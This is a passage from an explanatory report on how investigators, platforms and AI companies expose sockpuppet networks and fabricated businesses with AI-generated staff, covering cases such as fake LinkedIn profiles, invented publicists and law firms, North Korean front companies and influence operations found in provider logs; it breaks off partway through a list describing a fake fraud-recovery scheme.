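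A platform can also see connections on a scale that no outsider can. In August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about US AI and energy policy (Nitzberg 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). An outsider following the data centre debate closely might have noticed some of the 200, but would have had little chance of linking them to the other 199,800.

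### A thousand faces on LinkedIn

The best-known case of linking accounts by their images began when DiResta received a LinkedIn sales message from a Keenan Ramsey, who claimed to work for the software company RingCentral. According to NPR's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake*, DiResta looked closer because, in the profile picture, Ramsey wore only one earring, parts of her hair vanished and reappeared, and her eyes sat exactly in the middle of the frame. DiResta then received an identical message from another supposed RingCentral employee whose portrait also looked generated.

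DiResta and her colleague Josh Goldstein searched LinkedIn for similar profiles and found more than 1,000 in a few weeks. The portraits probably came from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that was then common. These generators learned from photographs cropped so that the eyes always fell in the same place, and the faces they produced had the same alignment. The profiles also listed similar job titles, two or three former employers without details, and near-identical degrees. Some claimed an undergraduate business degree from Columbia University, which doesn't offer one. The researchers found no trace of these people anywhere else online.

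To check whether the people existed, NPR asked 28 universities about 57 of the profiles, and none of the 21 that replied had a record of the supposed graduates. RingCentral said none of the 60 profiles naming it as an employer belonged to its staff. These replies are good evidence that the profiles NPR checked were false, though it checked only a small part of the thousand profiles.

The thousand profiles had similar faces, but they were probably the work of several vendors who used the same kind of image generator. The profiles named more than 70 businesses as employers, and several of those businesses said they had hired outside marketers. RingCentral blamed a vendor it declined to name. One marketing company, LIA, let customers choose from hundreds of AI-generated "avatars" for $300 a month, and another advertised a package with two avatar profiles for $1,300 a month. Identical messages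 are better evidence of a common operator than similar faces, because somebody had to write the message and send it from both accounts.

Eye alignment is now almost useless as a clue if the operator takes any care. Newer image models don't place every face in the same position, and even in 2022, cropping the picture would have been enough to defeat this check. NPR cites a study in which people picked out generated faces no better than by chance. Operators can also create an online history for a persona more easily now. Asking employers and universities still exposes an invented person, as it did with the invented scholars.

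### Customers as witnesses

None of these cases depended on tracing a payment, although a payment would be strong evidence because a bank account has an owner. The victims in the Orangemoody case knew about demands for money that Wikipedia's connection records didn't show. The Signpost reports that The Independent, a British newspaper, found and interviewed several of the people and companies affected, including a holiday firm and a jewellery designer. An investigator who contacts a network's customers may learn whom they paid, which the site usually can't see.

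Two administrators on French Wikipedia posed as customers of firms that sold Wikipedia editing and asked for examples of past work, which they could then look up. French Wikipedians announced in May 2020 that they had shut down more than 200 accounts, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020). They believed that 80 belonged to several French-language PR firms. The other 120 were probably run by companies' own PR departments, each interested only in its employer's article, so the 200 accounts had many operators.

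A firm that sells reviews, articles or followers has to convince buyers that it can deliver, and the samples it shows them link the accounts that produced them. Better text generation doesn't protect the firm from being exposed this way. It could invent samples, but buyers who check them would have reason to go elsewhere. This method can't expose an operator without customers, such as a government or the owner of a fabricated consultancy.

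### Accounts that keep human hours

Timing exposed many older networks because their accounts posted too fast, around the clock or all at once. Some evidence suggests that operators are now correcting this. Two Six Technologies' *Russian and Chinese malign influence actors are working smarter* (2026) compares pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X over three years. The company, which sells tools for countering influence campaigns, trained a separate machine-learning model for each country and year. It found that the median number of posts per day fell by 47% for pro-Russia accounts and 61% for pro-China accounts between 2024 and 2026. A shorter summary, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, adds that the accounts post more slowly, and that more of the pro-Russia accounts now go silent for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would.

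The models did fairly well on the kind of accounts they were built to find. On average, 86% of the accounts they labelled inauthentic really were (precision), and they caught 83% of the inauthentic accounts (recall). But the company searched for accounts that used pro-China or pro-Russia hashtags at least some of the time. It says this leaves out accounts that pose as citizens of another country and discuss only that country's politics, as well as accounts that exist to spread one story. These are closer to the personas of a fabricated think tank. Other investigators do sometimes find them. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) describes three sets of accounts that posed as US voters before the midterm elections and links them to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network.

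Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are not using AI agents to create accounts on a large scale. Its estimate of active pro-Russia accounts fell from 11,359 in one week of April 2024 to 9,375 in the same week of 2026, which fits that conclusion. Its pro-China estimate rose 83%, from 5,181 to 9,465, which fits less well. The company's estimates are minimums, and changes in how easily each year's model found accounts could explain part of either trend.

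The company doesn't try to link the accounts to a single operator. It describes them only as "state encouraged" and attributes them to China or Russia, partly because it assumes that nobody else would have the motive and resources. The assumption about resources is weaker when personas cost little to create.

Operators can also hide by using each account only once, which leaves investigators no history to compare. *The Techniques* describes how Secondary Infektion, an operation that spread forged documents, moved mostly to such burner accounts. But the accounts posted links in special-interest groups to stories the operation had published elsewhere, mainly on the blogging site Medium, and those links connected the accounts to one another.

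*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) tested a subtler clue, how an account's habits change over time. The study recorded each account's activity as a string of letters, such as T for a post and r for a repost, and split it into groups of four actions. It then measured how far each group differed from everything before it and plotted the differences for each account as a histogram. Accounts in the same campaign tended to have very similar histograms, while genuine users changed at a moderate and steady rate.

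Ariyarathne and colleagues' data included 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write their posts. Individually, the bots could pass for normal users, and their posting and reposting patterns changed much as people's did. But their mix of links, images and text changed more than genuine users' did, and they followed and promoted one another heavily. The clue was weaker for some other campaigns, including one from Uganda, and the researchers note that some campaigns employ real people. All the data is from before Twitter became X, so it can't show whether the clue works on today's agents, which an operator could give different habits from the start.

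### Sockpuppets on a network of AI agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, makes it possible to test sockpuppet detection on accounts that are meant to be automated. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had to remove the sockpuppets, which they call puppets, before studying how the agents interact. They flagged any agent that met at least one of four rules, which they had calibrated on accounts known to have a single operator.

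| Signal | Rule | Agents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Duplicate text | Posts by one agent or a cluster that score over 0.8 out of 1 for similarity | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Together the rules flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents (66.1%). Requiring each agent to show two signals cuts the number to 64,605 (37.0%), and requiring three cuts it to 32.

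Nearly all the agents with two signals must have shown bursts and duplicate text, because the other two rules flagged so few agents. About 64,000 agents showed both, compared with roughly 45,700 expected by chance if the signals were independent. The two signals therefore probably have a common cause, such as simple scripts that post the same template at high speed, so together they are weaker evidence against an agent than two independent signals would be.

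Lu and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts and judged that 94% were puppets, so the true figure is probably between 90% and 97%. But they don't say what an inspector had to see to confirm that an agent was a puppet, and two of the rules don't compare agents with one another. Posting three times in two seconds shows that software runs an account, which is expected on a network for software. An agent can also trigger the duplicate-text rule by repeating itself. Only the synchrony rule necessarily involves several agents, and it caught 27. The 94% is good evidence that the flagged accounts behave like crude scripts, but much weaker evidence that any two of them share an operator.

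The same check would also give a worse result on a site where puppets are a smaller share of accounts. If 94% of the flags are right, about 6,900 are wrong, and at most about 66,100 agents on Moltbook are not puppets. The rules therefore wrongly flag at least 10% of the agents that aren't puppets. If only 1% of a site's accounts were puppets, a tool with that error rate would flag mostly real accounts, and at most 9% of the accounts it flagged would be puppets.

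Lu and colleagues could not measure how many puppets they missed because they had no labelled set. Their duplicate-text rule misses paraphrased posts, so they describe 66.1% as a lower bound. Yet 46% of the agents triggered that rule, even though every agent on the network presumably has a language model that could reword its posts. It seems that many operators don't bother to hide when they are unlikely to be punished.

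### Honest people who look linked

Most of these clues also match innocent people. If 200 office staff share one network address, a search for shared addresses would match all 19,900 pairs of their accounts. Discarding the busiest addresses would remove most offices, but two sisters who argue with the same strangers from the family computer could still easily meet the rule that Kumar and colleagues used. Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy has separate sections on sharing an address and on "meatpuppetry", which means recruiting real people to back one side of a dispute.

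Behavioural evidence can mislead even experienced investigators. In 2015 a Wikipedia administrator linked the account Contribsx to two others that had been inactive for five years. The University of Sydney points out that technical records couldn't support a link that old, and the administrator admitted relying mainly on similar behaviour. In 2023 Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, asked a respected editor known as Bradv whether he was working with a paid-editing group. *What Jimbo's question revealed about scamming* (Smallbones, 2023) reports that the site's arbitration committee found the evidence behind the question seriously flawed. An honest editor can do little to refute such a charge, because no record shows that a link doesn't exist.

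Readers also tend to treat links between accounts as proof of who runs them. In 2022 researchers mapped 86 banned Wikipedia editors, most often banned for sockpuppeting, and the articles on which their paths had crossed. The Signpost (2022) complains that some news stories treated the network as proof of Russian government editing, which it did not establish. If one data centre hosted a whole network, an outage there should stop every account at once. Viral posts claimed that strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, but Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

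Genuine campaigners are the hardest people to tell apart from sockpuppets because they also coordinate. They repost the same messages within minutes, copy suggested wording from a newsletter and go quiet after the vote, so a search for coordinated behaviour will rightly find them. One way to separate the two is to compare what the accounts do outside the campaign. Two campaigners against a new airport will probably have different interests, friends and daily routines, while personas that one person runs by hand often share these. This comparison works less well now that an operator can ask an AI model to invent a separate life for each persona, so investigators increasingly have to contact the campaigners to check that each one exists.

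## Companies with AI-made staff and what gave them away

A fabricated company has to deal with customers, journalists or job applicants, and any of them may check who is writing to them. Several of the best-documented cases were discovered because one recipient found a message or parcel odd.

### Movchan Agency's publicists

In late July 2026, the Futurism reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré received an email from June Barton, supposedly a publicist at a firm called VectorGuideHQ, offering her an account on the wellness app RiseGuide and a call with its founder. RiseGuide is a real company that had hired the UK-based PR firm Movchan Agency, but Barton was made up.

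Barton's headshot looked generated to Dupré, though in the inbox it was too small to show any detail. When she opened it in a new tab, she saw the watermark of a website that generates faces. She then looked up the domain in Barton's email address, and it redirected to the site of Nadya Movchan, the agency's founder. The redirect was better evidence because it led to the operator, whereas a real publicist might use a generated portrait out of shyness. RiseGuide's founder confirmed that he employed the agency. He and Joi AI, another client, both said they had not known about the AI-generated publicists. Movchan then confirmed that 15 names were fabricated, as reported in PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026).

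Movchan said the personas were a temporary measure, begun a few months earlier when the agency's own domain had trouble delivering email. She said the agency had bought "pre-warmed" mailboxes, which have already sent enough mail for spam filters to trust them, and that the vendor had set the names and pictures. But Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that Ellen Chang, a freelance journalist, searched her inbox after reading Dupré's article and found dozens of the pitches. One dated from October 2025, so the practice had lasted at least nine months. That pitch proposed a meeting in Los Angeles with a founder who was attending a conference in Las Vegas.

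If Movchan's account of the vendor is right, other customers may have received the same names and faces. Finding a June Barton at a second firm would suggest that the persona came from the vendor and not from Movchan. The trade resembles the renting of LinkedIn avatars. According to Tax Policy Associates (2023), the man behind another PR business admitted in 2023 to using rented avatars for mass outreach and called it common practice.

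Some of the fake publicists' pitches led to published stories. Journalists had little reason to look into the sender, because the client was real and the interview would be with a real founder. Tech.eu's own writer had received legitimate pitches from the agency for years and had published interviews from them.

### Commonwealth Legal

In late March 2024, Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received a copyright notice from Commonwealth Legal, supposedly an Arizona law firm with 12 attorneys. The notice gave him five business days to credit a photograph on his site to the firm's client, a gadget-review site called Tech4Gods, with a link.

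The firm almost certainly did not exist. The photograph came from Unsplash, which offers free pictures, and the owner of Tech4Gods, Daniel Barczak, said he owned no images on the web. Whoever sent the notice wanted the link, because links from established sites can raise a page's position in Google's results. The demand for a link also made Smith suspicious. A rights holder usually wants the picture removed or a payment, but this sender asked for neither and warned that removing the picture would not settle the matter.

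Smith and 404 Media checked the firm in *A Law Firm of AI Generated Lawyers Is Sending Fake Threats*. Its address was on the fourth floor of a one-storey building, and neither phone number worked. They couldn't find any of the attorneys in searches for lawyers or on LinkedIn, and a reverse image search for their faces led only to a service that sold generated portraits. The detection company Reality Defender judged all the faces it scanned to be AI-generated. Ars Technica's *Fake AI law firms are sending fake DMCA threats* (2024) adds that the biographies made little sense. One described an attorney who combined copyright work with high-stakes criminal defence, which few lawyers do.

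The failed search for the lawyers is probably the strongest of these checks. Lawyers need a licence, so an outside body keeps a list that the operator cannot edit. An invented consultancy or marketing agency would face no such check.

The firm's site carried a 2018 copyright date, but its domain registration dated from 1 March 2024, about a month before the firm was exposed. The scheme goes back to at least 2022, when an education blogger uncovered a similar demand from another nonexistent firm, Arthur Davidson Law Firm. An operator whose fake firm is exposed can create another for the cost of a domain and some portraits.

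Neither article names the operator. Barczak gained from the links and admitted buying links in the past. He denied any part in the notices, though, and suggested that a link builder he had dismissed might be taking revenge. As with the fake citations on SSRN, the person who gains may not be the operator.

### North Korean front companies

BlockNovas, SoftGlide and Angeloper Agency posed as cryptocurrency consultancies hiring developers. BlockNovas listed 14 staff and claimed more than 12 years in business. The security company Silent Push found that all three were fronts for North Korean hackers, who used the hiring process to get applicants to install malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

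The published accounts do not say what first drew attention to the companies. Security researchers were already tracking this hacking campaign, which they call Contagious Interview, so they probably found the companies through its malware.

Once researchers had the company names, checks quickly discredited the companies' claims. The Hacker News' *North Korean Hackers Spread Malware* (2025) reports that BlockNovas had been in the company register for only about a year. Reuters' *North Korean cyber spies created U.S. firms to dupe crypto developers* (2025) reports that journalists could not find the people named in the registration papers for BlockNovas and SoftGlide. BlockNovas's address in South Carolina looked like an empty lot on Google Maps, and a small tax office in Buffalo, New York, appeared to have registered SoftGlide. The operators had used AI tools such as Remaker to make staff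 profiles, which Silent Push's *Contagious Interview* describes as a way to add credibility.

The operators left evidence that linked the companies. Researchers found a status page on a BlockNovas subdomain that monitored SoftGlide's domain, one of Angeloper's and a server that controlled the malware. The security company Trend Micro separately traced the wider campaign through several layers of disguise to Russian network addresses. Some belonged to a company in Khasan, a mile from the North Korean border.

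The FBI seized the BlockNovas domain in April 2025, about a year after the company was registered. At least one developer had reportedly lost control of a cryptocurrency wallet by September 2024. The registration was genuine, and the New Mexico secretary of state's office told Reuters that the filing met state law and that the office had no way of knowing about the company's link to North Korea.

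A later operation used real people, so an applicant who insisted on seeing an employee would have seen a real face. For Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam*, a reporter applied for an engineering job and joined a video call with two men, one of whom called himself Anthony Lander and said he lived in Miami. The hackers behind the scheme had recruited freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh, who interviewed candidates and answered questions from suspicious ones without knowing whom they worked for.

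One sign was that the interviewers went ahead although the reporter's LinkedIn profile described a journalist who investigates digital deception and the reporter had no engineering experience. The freelancers provided much stronger evidence. Hiring them gave the operation real faces, but it also left witnesses and a payment trail. Six workers spoke to the reporter, who also obtained internal messages and the addresses used for cryptocurrency payments. The analysis firm TRM Labs examined two of the wallets, Google's threat researchers found overlaps with a North Korean group they already tracked, and an independent malware expert called the operation almost certainly North Korean.

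The hackers moved from one company name to another, including Genusix Labs and Keras Labs, while the reporter was tracking them. Such a scheme therefore lasts longer than any one of its companies.

### Shops with invented owners

C'est La Vie was supposedly a jewellery shop in Birmingham that a couple called Eileen and Patrick had run for 29 years. In later advertisements Patrick had died, and Eileen was closing the business with 80% off everything. Customers received cheap goods from Asia, which one described as "lumps of resin".

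Those parcels exposed the shop, and buyers complained on Trustpilot, where C'est La Vie and a similar clothing shop, Mabel & Daisy, together received more than 500 one-star reviews. BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* found that C'est La Vie's returns address was in China. Mark Lee, a professor of AI at the University of Birmingham, thought the couple's pictures were too perfect and staged to be real, but noted that older giveaways such as malformed hands were gone.

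The shop's reaction to questions revealed more than the pictures did. Within hours of the BBC first contacting it, the shop announced on its site that everything had sold out. It then briefly changed its name to "Alice and Fred" before changing it back, which a family shop with 29 years of customers would have no reason to do.

C'est La Vie had traded for at least about two months before the BBC's report in October 2025. A genuine jeweller in Ontario with the same business name began receiving complaints from the other company's customers that summer, according to the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*. Meta later removed content by six such companies that the BBC had flagged, according to the BBC's *Meta accused of letting AI sellers 'run rampant'*.

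Mabel & Daisy claimed to be run by a mother and daughter in Bristol but had an address in Hong Kong. One customer realised this when Chinese characters appeared as her payment went through. An operator can generate a new fictional family in minutes but still needs an account in someone's name to receive the money.

Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Visual investigation*, identified dozens of similar shops aimed at Americans. Denny Svehla, a musician in Illinois, bought hats from a craftsman who had supposedly been making caps by hand since 1973. He became suspicious when a shipping update showed the parcel leaving mainland China. At least three sites, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, made similar pitches. The journalists also found four almost identical videos in which different men, apparently in the same garage, recited the same script about making lamps. The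 shared script suggests a common source, which could again be a vendor with several customers.

The lamp shop Aluné claimed to have been in New York for two decades and gave an address between Chanel and Versace, but journalists who visited found no trace of it there. Its site disappeared after some weeks online. Such shops often close or switch to another product by the time buyers complain, so a shopper who looks for bad reviews may find none yet.

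### Invented reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter at The Wire by Acutus. The site claimed to have many contributors. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software.

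The email was strange for a reporter to send because it gave the full title of a supposedly unwritten story, framed the subject in a loaded way, offered only a written interview and came from a shared address. Searches for Chen turned up no such reporter. The detection tool Pangram flagged the email as AI-generated, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*.

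A real reporter might also use AI to draft an email, so the website's code is better evidence. Every visitor's browser downloads part of that code, and Futurism reports that it had fields named "AI interviewer" and "reporter agent". Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) explains that Johnston could reconstruct the form a person would fill in to order an article. The site had published 94 articles over several months, and it published nothing new after his report.

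The evidence about who ran Acutus is less direct. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, two of them by Patrick Hynes, president of the PR firm Novus Public Affairs, and almost all the articles favoured causes and companies that Novus represents, so a connection with Novus is likely. Novus also lists as a client the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fundraising group with ties to OpenAI executives. These ties do not show that the group paid for the site or knew of it, and both the group and OpenAI have distanced themselves. The company whose model wrote the articles could presumably see the account that generated them. AI companies have found invented news sites, law firms and a think tank this way.

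*Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises an investigation by the trade publication Press Gazette, which found that four financial writers appeared to be invented. Together they had published more than 1,000 articles in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost. Each claimed to be an independent freelancer, so if one operator ran them, they were sockpuppets and not an organization.

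Their headshots were either stock photographs or probably AI-generated, and none had a clear online history outside financial writing. They often recommended cryptocurrencies promoted by clients of the PR firm MarketAcross. The most prolific of them had a website, now defunct, that was listed at the same address as a company started by MarketAcross's founders. No outlet could show Press Gazette that its contributor was real, and none of the four replied to questions.

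The firm denies that its employees operate the profiles and says any activity appears to be years old. The evidence also fits a few real people dishonestly writing under pen names for a PR client. One project the writers promoted collapsed in 2017, so the first articles appeared more than eight years before Press Gazette's May 2026 report.

Other cases suggest that few people ask for proof that the people a company presents are real. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) describes an art-supplies website's fake "expert in residence". *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, 2026) reports that the tool's vendor posted testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist, although the province had approved the product.

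### Careless clues and costly ones

The table sorts the clues from these cases by whether the operator could easily have removed them and still run the same scheme. "Financial writers" refers to the four freelancers, and "Genusix Labs" to the later North Korean operation.

| Clue | Left through carelessness | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Movchan: generator's watermark; Commonwealth Legal: faces traceable to a portrait service; BlockNovas: AI-made staff pictures; C'est La Vie: staged-looking owners; financial writers: stock or generated headshots | None |
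| Domain and website | Movchan: redirect to the agency; Commonwealth Legal: domain newer than the claimed firm; BlockNovas: status page listing sister companies; Acutus: "reporter agent" in the code | None |
| Company registry and address | BlockNovas: registration 11 years too recent; BlockNovas: empty lot; Commonwealth Legal: nonexistent fourth floor; financial writers: address shared with a PR company | BlockNovas: registrants nobody could find; Commonwealth Legal: attorneys missing from lawyer searches |
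| Text | Movchan: wrong city for a conference; Commonwealth Legal: implausible biographies; Acutus: odd, machine-written email | None |
| Contact | Commonwealth Legal: dead phone numbers; C'est La Vie: new name after a press query | Movchan: client confirmed the agency's role; financial writers: no editor could show they were real; Genusix Labs: hired interviewers talked |
| Money and other gains | None | C'est La Vie: goods and returns address in Asia; Mabel & Daisy: foreign payment details; Genusix Labs: traced wallets; Commonwealth Legal: link demanded for one site; Acutus: articles favouring one firm's clients; financial writers: praise for one firm's clients |

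Of the 29 clues, 18 came from carelessness and 11 were hard to avoid. The sorting involves some judgement, because an operator could avoid two of the 11 by paying a British company to handle returns and a real person to lend a name to a registration. Counting those two as careless changes the totals to 20 and 9.

All 12 clues from images, websites and text came from careless mistakes. An operator could have removed each one by cropping a portrait, dropping a redirect or rereading an email, and newer AI tools make some of those mistakes less likely. Careless operators are overrepresented among known cases, so these clues are probably rarer among companies that nobody has caught.

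Most of the stronger clues appear only once the scheme starts to work. Svehla saw where his caps came from after he had paid, and investigators could trace the hackers' wallets only after the hackers began paying people. A careful operator would still leave evidence, but more of it would appear after someone had lost money. Commonwealth Legal is an exception, because its first message contained the demand that gave away its purpose.

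Contacting a supposed employee is a weaker check than it seems. The aviation company Blade had an invented spokesman, Simon McLaren, for three years without needing AI. Its chief executive played McLaren in phone calls with reporters and admitted it only after Business Insider tried to verify McLaren's identity, according to Slashdot's *Blade, the Uber for Helicopters and Chartered Jets, Had a Fake Spokesperson*. A voice model could now make such calls. Operators can also avoid contact. Waugh (2025), in *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content*, describes three linked agencies that often ignore journalists' follow-up questions and keep changing their email addresses to avoid being blocked. The more useful contacts in the table are clients, editors and former workers, because the operator does not control what they say.

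How long a company lasted seems to depend more on whom it dealt with than on how well its operator had made it. Commonwealth Legal threatened a technology writer and lasted about a month. The Movchan personas offered journalists something they could use and lasted at least nine months. The four financial writers supplied editors with articles for years. Commonwealth Legal's duration is counted from the registration of its domain, and the others are minimums.

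### What an invented company costs

*Full-Spectrum Synthetic Organizations* (2026), a working paper by an independent security researcher, estimates that a complete fake organization, including executives who can appear in deepfake video, costs under $500 to set up. The support for this figure is weak. The researcher published the paper on Zenodo, a repository where anyone can post work, and it also presents the researcher's own system for detecting such organizations, which looks more useful if the organizations are cheap to make.

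The figure is plausible for the visible parts of a company. Commonwealth Legal seems to have consisted of little more than a cheap domain, stock pictures, generated faces and some text. But none of these operators has published accounts, and a low set-up cost doesn't show how much it takes to keep people convinced. Commonwealth Legal did not convince a recipient who looked up its address. The hackers behind the later North Korean operation got through a video call, but they had to pay freelancers in four countries to do it.

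## What AI companies see in their own logs

An operator who uses a commercial AI model to write for fifteen personas often sends every request through one account. The provider's logs then show one customer requesting text for all fifteen personas, which look like unrelated people to readers. The requests sometimes include instructions about what each persona should hide.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network of social media channels, who asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One account had more than 600,000 followers and another had 827, so an outsider would have had little reason to connect them.

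The provider also avoids most of the chance matches that come from comparing every pair of accounts, because it starts with one customer's texts and searches for each of them, and two people almost never write the same paragraph independently. Very short texts are weaker evidence. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a marketing company in the Philippines generated thousands of comments, many of them praising the president. They were typically ten words or fewer, so real supporters could easily have written some of the same comments.

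Accounts that post text from the same author may still have different operators, though, because a content farm can sell to customers who don't know one another. OpenAI could not confirm how its user's texts reached the accounts that posted them. Providers therefore also look for signs of deception in the prompts, which can be explicit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a man in Bangladesh who had Claude write invented stories for livestreams and boasted that "no one knows the news is fake".

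### How providers investigate

Anthropic explains that an AI company may see an operation while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material, whereas a social media site usually sees it once the posts are circulating. The AI company can't see what happens after the material leaves its service, so it relies on public research, press reports and data from other companies to find out.

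Account data can contradict a persona's claimed background. OpenAI banned users who wrote emails for the staff of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The emails were in polished English, but the users wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters typical of mainland China, rather than the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. They were mostly active during mainland business hours, but this is weak evidence because Hong Kong is in the same time zone. One user also wanted help installing software that swaps faces in live video.

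Operators also upload their own internal documents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about running Facebook accounts. The reports recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI had a copy of this plan even if the methods would have worked on Facebook.

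Many investigations begin with a tip, so companies often use their logs to learn more about activity that somebody else has already noticed. An outside research project, All Eyes on Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the first lead came from WhatsApp.

### A think tank with borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute (IBI) described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website offered research papers, a list of distinguished experts and a "sovereignty index" that rated countries. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that were promoting the institute. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the evidence.

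The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign in the wording that they were Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Investigators found the comments on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with IBI's name and logo, and others came from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except post the institute's articles.

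The same users connected IBI to other outlets. One also wrote posts for Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), a German-language Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Some of these channels shared IBI's posts, but their readers couldn't have known that one person had made all the logos.

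The articles on IBI's website had not come from OpenAI's models, so investigators had to examine them as any outsider would. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of socialists, liberals and greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Hardly any English or German speaker would use that word, so the article was probably a machine translation that had left it unchanged. This would be weak evidence on its own, because Israel has a large Russian-speaking population and a genuine Israeli institute might well employ Russian speakers.

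The copied articles are stronger evidence, and anyone can check them. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but IBI credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and showed her photograph. One of the real authors is Kate Hooper. The site changed the credit to Hooper after OpenAI published its findings, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

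The index could serve a political purpose without invented data. OpenAI says the index cast Russia in a favourable light, and most of the country reports OpenAI sampled were critical of Western governments. One report ranked the United States first in the world for sovereignty but accused President Trump of giving some of it away in Beijing.

IBI mostly used the names of real people. Its list of experts included Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, as well as two scholars who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with it. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations had never heard of it. Searching for the names online would have reassured a suspicious reader, but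 emailing two or three of the experts would have exposed the list. Brandt also reports Meta's finding that the operators tried to place papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites.

IBI "strongly rejects" the claims, according to The Jerusalem Post. It says it publishes original research and credits its sources in full, and it argues that citations by third parties do not prove cooperation or funding. The last point is a fair objection to part of the case, because people in Russia could promote an institute they did not run. But some of the posts they generated appeared on accounts in IBI's own name, and an article credited to a food scientist is hard to reconcile with careful sourcing. Brandt adds that IBI's reply left out UNICEF's denial of a partnership, and that the site lists no founder or leader.

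A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI cannot determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

### Seventy newsrooms and one account

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an account used to write articles for about 70 invented news sites. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, and the operator gave each one a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, promoted the articles in comments. Anthropic says it traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France.

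The prompts always specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others by real journalists, sometimes slanting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

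An outsider could have linked many of these sites without the logs. The operator registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted them all on shared infrastructure. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025. On 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic has published a sample of the domains and the technical identifier the sites share, so other investigators can test the links.

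They can't test the attribution in the same way. Anthropic does not explain what connects the account to LKM Company, and a domain registered from France identifies only a country. LKM Company does not appear to have replied publicly.

Anthropic also could not confirm who paid for the articles. The sites took different political sides in different places, so Anthropic infers that the agency served paying clients. It sees signs that one or more customers had a stake in the DRC's conflict with Rwanda, since the sites ran 318 articles on the DRC that typically supported its government. But those articles are less than 4% of the total. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work. The articles were also designed to raise the sites' search rankings, so some of them may have been filler.

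### Law firms for people who had already lost money

In February 2026, OpenAI exposed fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. It banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that had produced material for at least six such firms. Some of the users also impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

The scheme ran in stages:

1. The scammers published posts and advertisements for the firms and sent anyone who responded to a private messaging app.
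2. A supposed attorney promised to charge nothing until the victim had recovered everything, and claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court.
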